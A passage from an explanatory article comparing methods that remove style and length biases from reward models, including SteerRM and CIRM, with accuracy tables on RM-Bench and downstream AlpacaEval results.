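| Normal | 74.2 | 73.1 |
| Hard | 46.2 | 53.5 |

Accuracy on Easy comparisons fell partly because the original reward models had sometimes chosen the better response for its style. Normal comparisons are a better measure of the method's harm to accuracy because the styles match, and accuracy on them fell by only about one point. However, accuracy on Hard comparisons is still about 20 points lower than on Normal ones. Part of that gap is probably due to length, which SteerRM's pairs hold nearly constant. The method also raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Google's Gemma on Hard comparisons, from 39.1 to 44.8 per cent.

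SteerRM works less well with features taken from another reward model. When Sun and colleagues applied Skywork's ten features to a reward model called Tulu, its accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent. But its accuracy on Normal comparisons fell from 73.8 to 63.4 per cent, so the correction had removed information that Tulu used to judge content. Features from Tulu's own states raised Hard accuracy less, to 44.2 per cent, and barely changed Normal accuracy.

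Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler correction without sparse autoencoders. At each selected layer, they subtracted the average difference between the internal states for Markdown and plain text. Skywork's accuracy rose from 47.3 to 81.5 per cent on Hard comparisons but fell from 88.9 to 20.8 per cent on Easy ones. They conclude that effective correction requires sparse features.

That conclusion goes too far. Their simpler method may have failed because it subtracts the same amount from every response, even those without Markdown. Fein and colleagues instead remove only as much of a direction as each response's final state contains, and they largely eliminated the effect of length in controlled tests without an autoencoder.

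Even a perfect version of SteerRM would leave a reward model unable to detect Markdown, so the model couldn't reward a list where it helps the reader. People seem to like lists, so the method is better suited to judging which answer is correct than to predicting votes on Arena.

### Holding neurons at a typical value

In April 2026, Shinoda and colleagues introduced a similar method called CIRM. It works on individual neurons, the basic units of the network, and covers five surface properties: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt.

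The researchers ran 500 examples from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, through a reward model. They looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with each property. When the reward model scores new responses, CIRM replaces the activity of those neurons with their median value over the 500 examples. The corrected comparison is

r(x1, m*) − r(x2, m*),

where x1 and x2 are the two responses and m* is the set of median values. In causal terms, a response can affect its score through the selected neurons or through the rest of the network. Fixing the neurons at the same values for both responses blocks the route through them. This removes only the bias if the neurons carry nothing else, but Shinoda and colleagues chose them by correlation, so some may also carry information about content.

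The table shows the accuracy on RM-Bench of CIRM and two corrections that use only length. One subtracts 0.001 points per character from the score. The other, local regression, estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the estimated effect.

| Reward model and correction | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 | 67.95 |
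| GRM, length penalty | 84.00 | 71.56 | 51.25 | 68.94 |
| GRM, local regression | 69.52 | 70.20 | 66.96 | 68.89 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.18 | 71.87 | 47.59 | 68.55 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 88.95 | 75.74 | 49.04 | 71.24 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids the losses on Easy comparisons that the other methods cause. But it also has little effect on Hard comparisons, where it raised GRM's accuracy by less than two points and slightly lowered FsfairX's. CIRM edited only about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons, which the researchers suspect explains the weak result. The simple length penalty had the highest overall accuracy for both reward models. Local regression overcorrected FsfairX, which became much more accurate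 when the worse response had the richer style than when the better one did.

CIRM looks more useful when the reward model supplies training labels. With CIRM, the Llama 3 chat model trained on GRM's labels improved from 37.5 to 41.9 per cent on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and from 47.5 to 50.1 per cent on the raw version. With FsfairX's labels, both scores rose by less than two points. A Gemma 2 chat model trained on GRM's labels gained less than half a point on the length-controlled version, and its raw score fell by slightly more than that gain.

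The Llama 3 model's responses were no shorter after training with the corrected GRM, so brevity can't explain the improvement. The correction also covers four properties besides length, so those may have affected which responses GRM scored higher.
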